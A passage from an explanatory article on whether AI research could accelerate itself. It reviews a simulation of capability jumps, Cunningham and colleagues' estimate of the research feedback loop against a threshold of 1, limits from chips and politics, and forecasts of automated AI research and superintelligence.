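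The results are weak evidence about how likely such jumps are. A step takes the same time whether the AI examines ten points or a million, so better algorithms can search many more points in no extra time. The heights come from a method for drawing artificial mountain ranges, which gives neighbouring points similar values. niplav expects real algorithms to differ far more, with most having no intelligence and very few having a great deal. That would probably make jumps rarer and larger. Each setting was also run only once, one of the 14 runs was probably invalid, and niplav later commented that he no longer endorsed the post very much.

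If many systems searched for improvements instead of one, the best system's capability would probably jump sooner, because at least one of them is more likely to start near a highly capable design. The population's average capability would follow only once the other systems had copied that design.

### How strong the feedback loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether current AI progress meets the condition for acceleration. They define self-sustaining acceleration as growth that keeps speeding up without any increase in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. In their model it occurs if

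return to research × research gain per point × points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

where the points are those of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate the terms as follows:

1. Algorithmic progress has cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. Research effort, measured by staff and computing power for experiments, has also roughly tripled each year. The return to research is the ratio of the two growth rates, which is about 1.
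2. When algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, the index rises by about 6.5 points.
3. The product exceeds 1 if each extra point makes research at least 1/6.5, or 15%, more productive.

There is almost no direct evidence on the gain per point, so Cunningham and colleagues use a rough comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a survey Anthropic published in 2026, its engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, well below the threshold. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive.

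This conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The estimate of algorithmic progress covers only pretraining, and other researchers put progress across the whole development process at a factor of 3.5 or even 10 a year. The productivity figures vary too, with technical workers in a METR survey reporting gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The table shows the product of the three terms for each combination, assuming every productivity gain came from the same 16 points.

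| Gain in research productivity | Algorithms improve 3 times a year | 3.5 times a year | 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 0.64 | 1.18 |

Only the most extreme combination exceeds 1. That combination probably overstates the loop's strength, because Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely too high. Engineers' work is also only one input to research, so making engineers four times as productive speeds up research by less than fourfold. On the other hand, the latest few of the 16 points may have raised productivity much more than the first few did, and an average over all 16 would not show that recent strengthening.

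A calculation based on spending gives a similar answer. If an extra point is equivalent to having 15% to 30% more copies of a model, it raises total research effort by that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. At 30%, that share would have to exceed about half to meet the condition. At 15%, even spending the entire budget on AI researchers would not quite be enough. Companies don't publish this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low.

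But the share is growing fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. Models' research taste also seems to be improving. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024, though lines of code are a poor measure of scientific progress.

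A shortage of chips could weaken the loop before it becomes self-sustaining. Gundlach and colleagues, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that recent algorithmic advances help large training runs much more than small ones. If this is always true of good algorithms, a population that invents better ones without getting more chips will soon stop benefiting from them. But the pattern may instead exist because developers who expect more computing power every year have little reason to search for algorithms that work without it. AI systems doing research with a fixed supply of chips might search for those algorithms.

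Revenue from better AI can relieve a shortage of chips by paying for more of them. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their estimate because, they argue, it works more slowly. It also meets political resistance. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Acceleration may also be limited to a narrow range of abilities. AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, which include many ways of making algorithms more efficient. A population could therefore get better quickly at optimising its own training but slowly at work that is hard to check. The system that is best at AI research might then not be the best at anything else.

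Even an accurate measurement would not show how far growth will go. Ord points out that a singularity depends on the whole future course of returns and generation times, while a measurement covers only a short period. He recommends that companies report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and for later training on problems with checkable answers.

### Forecasts that depend on these values

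In August 2025, METR asked experts and skilled forecasters how likely the growth rate of effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic progress, was to triple by 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median forecaster said 8%. Both groups answered before most of the evidence from 2026 came out.

Under one forecaster's settings, the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of AI that fully automates coding, and a 43% chance that it would follow within three years. That forecaster raised these figures to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model omits automated chip research and wider economic automation, and because labs with abundant AI labour could move to research that needs fewer experiments.

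The dates in AI timeline forecasts can depend on a single uncertain value. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) mainly criticizes a setting in the AI Futures model for whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Changing this setting can move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's model doesn't use time horizons and predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. Because it doesn't separate research taste from software engineering, it doesn't estimate how fast capability would grow after that.
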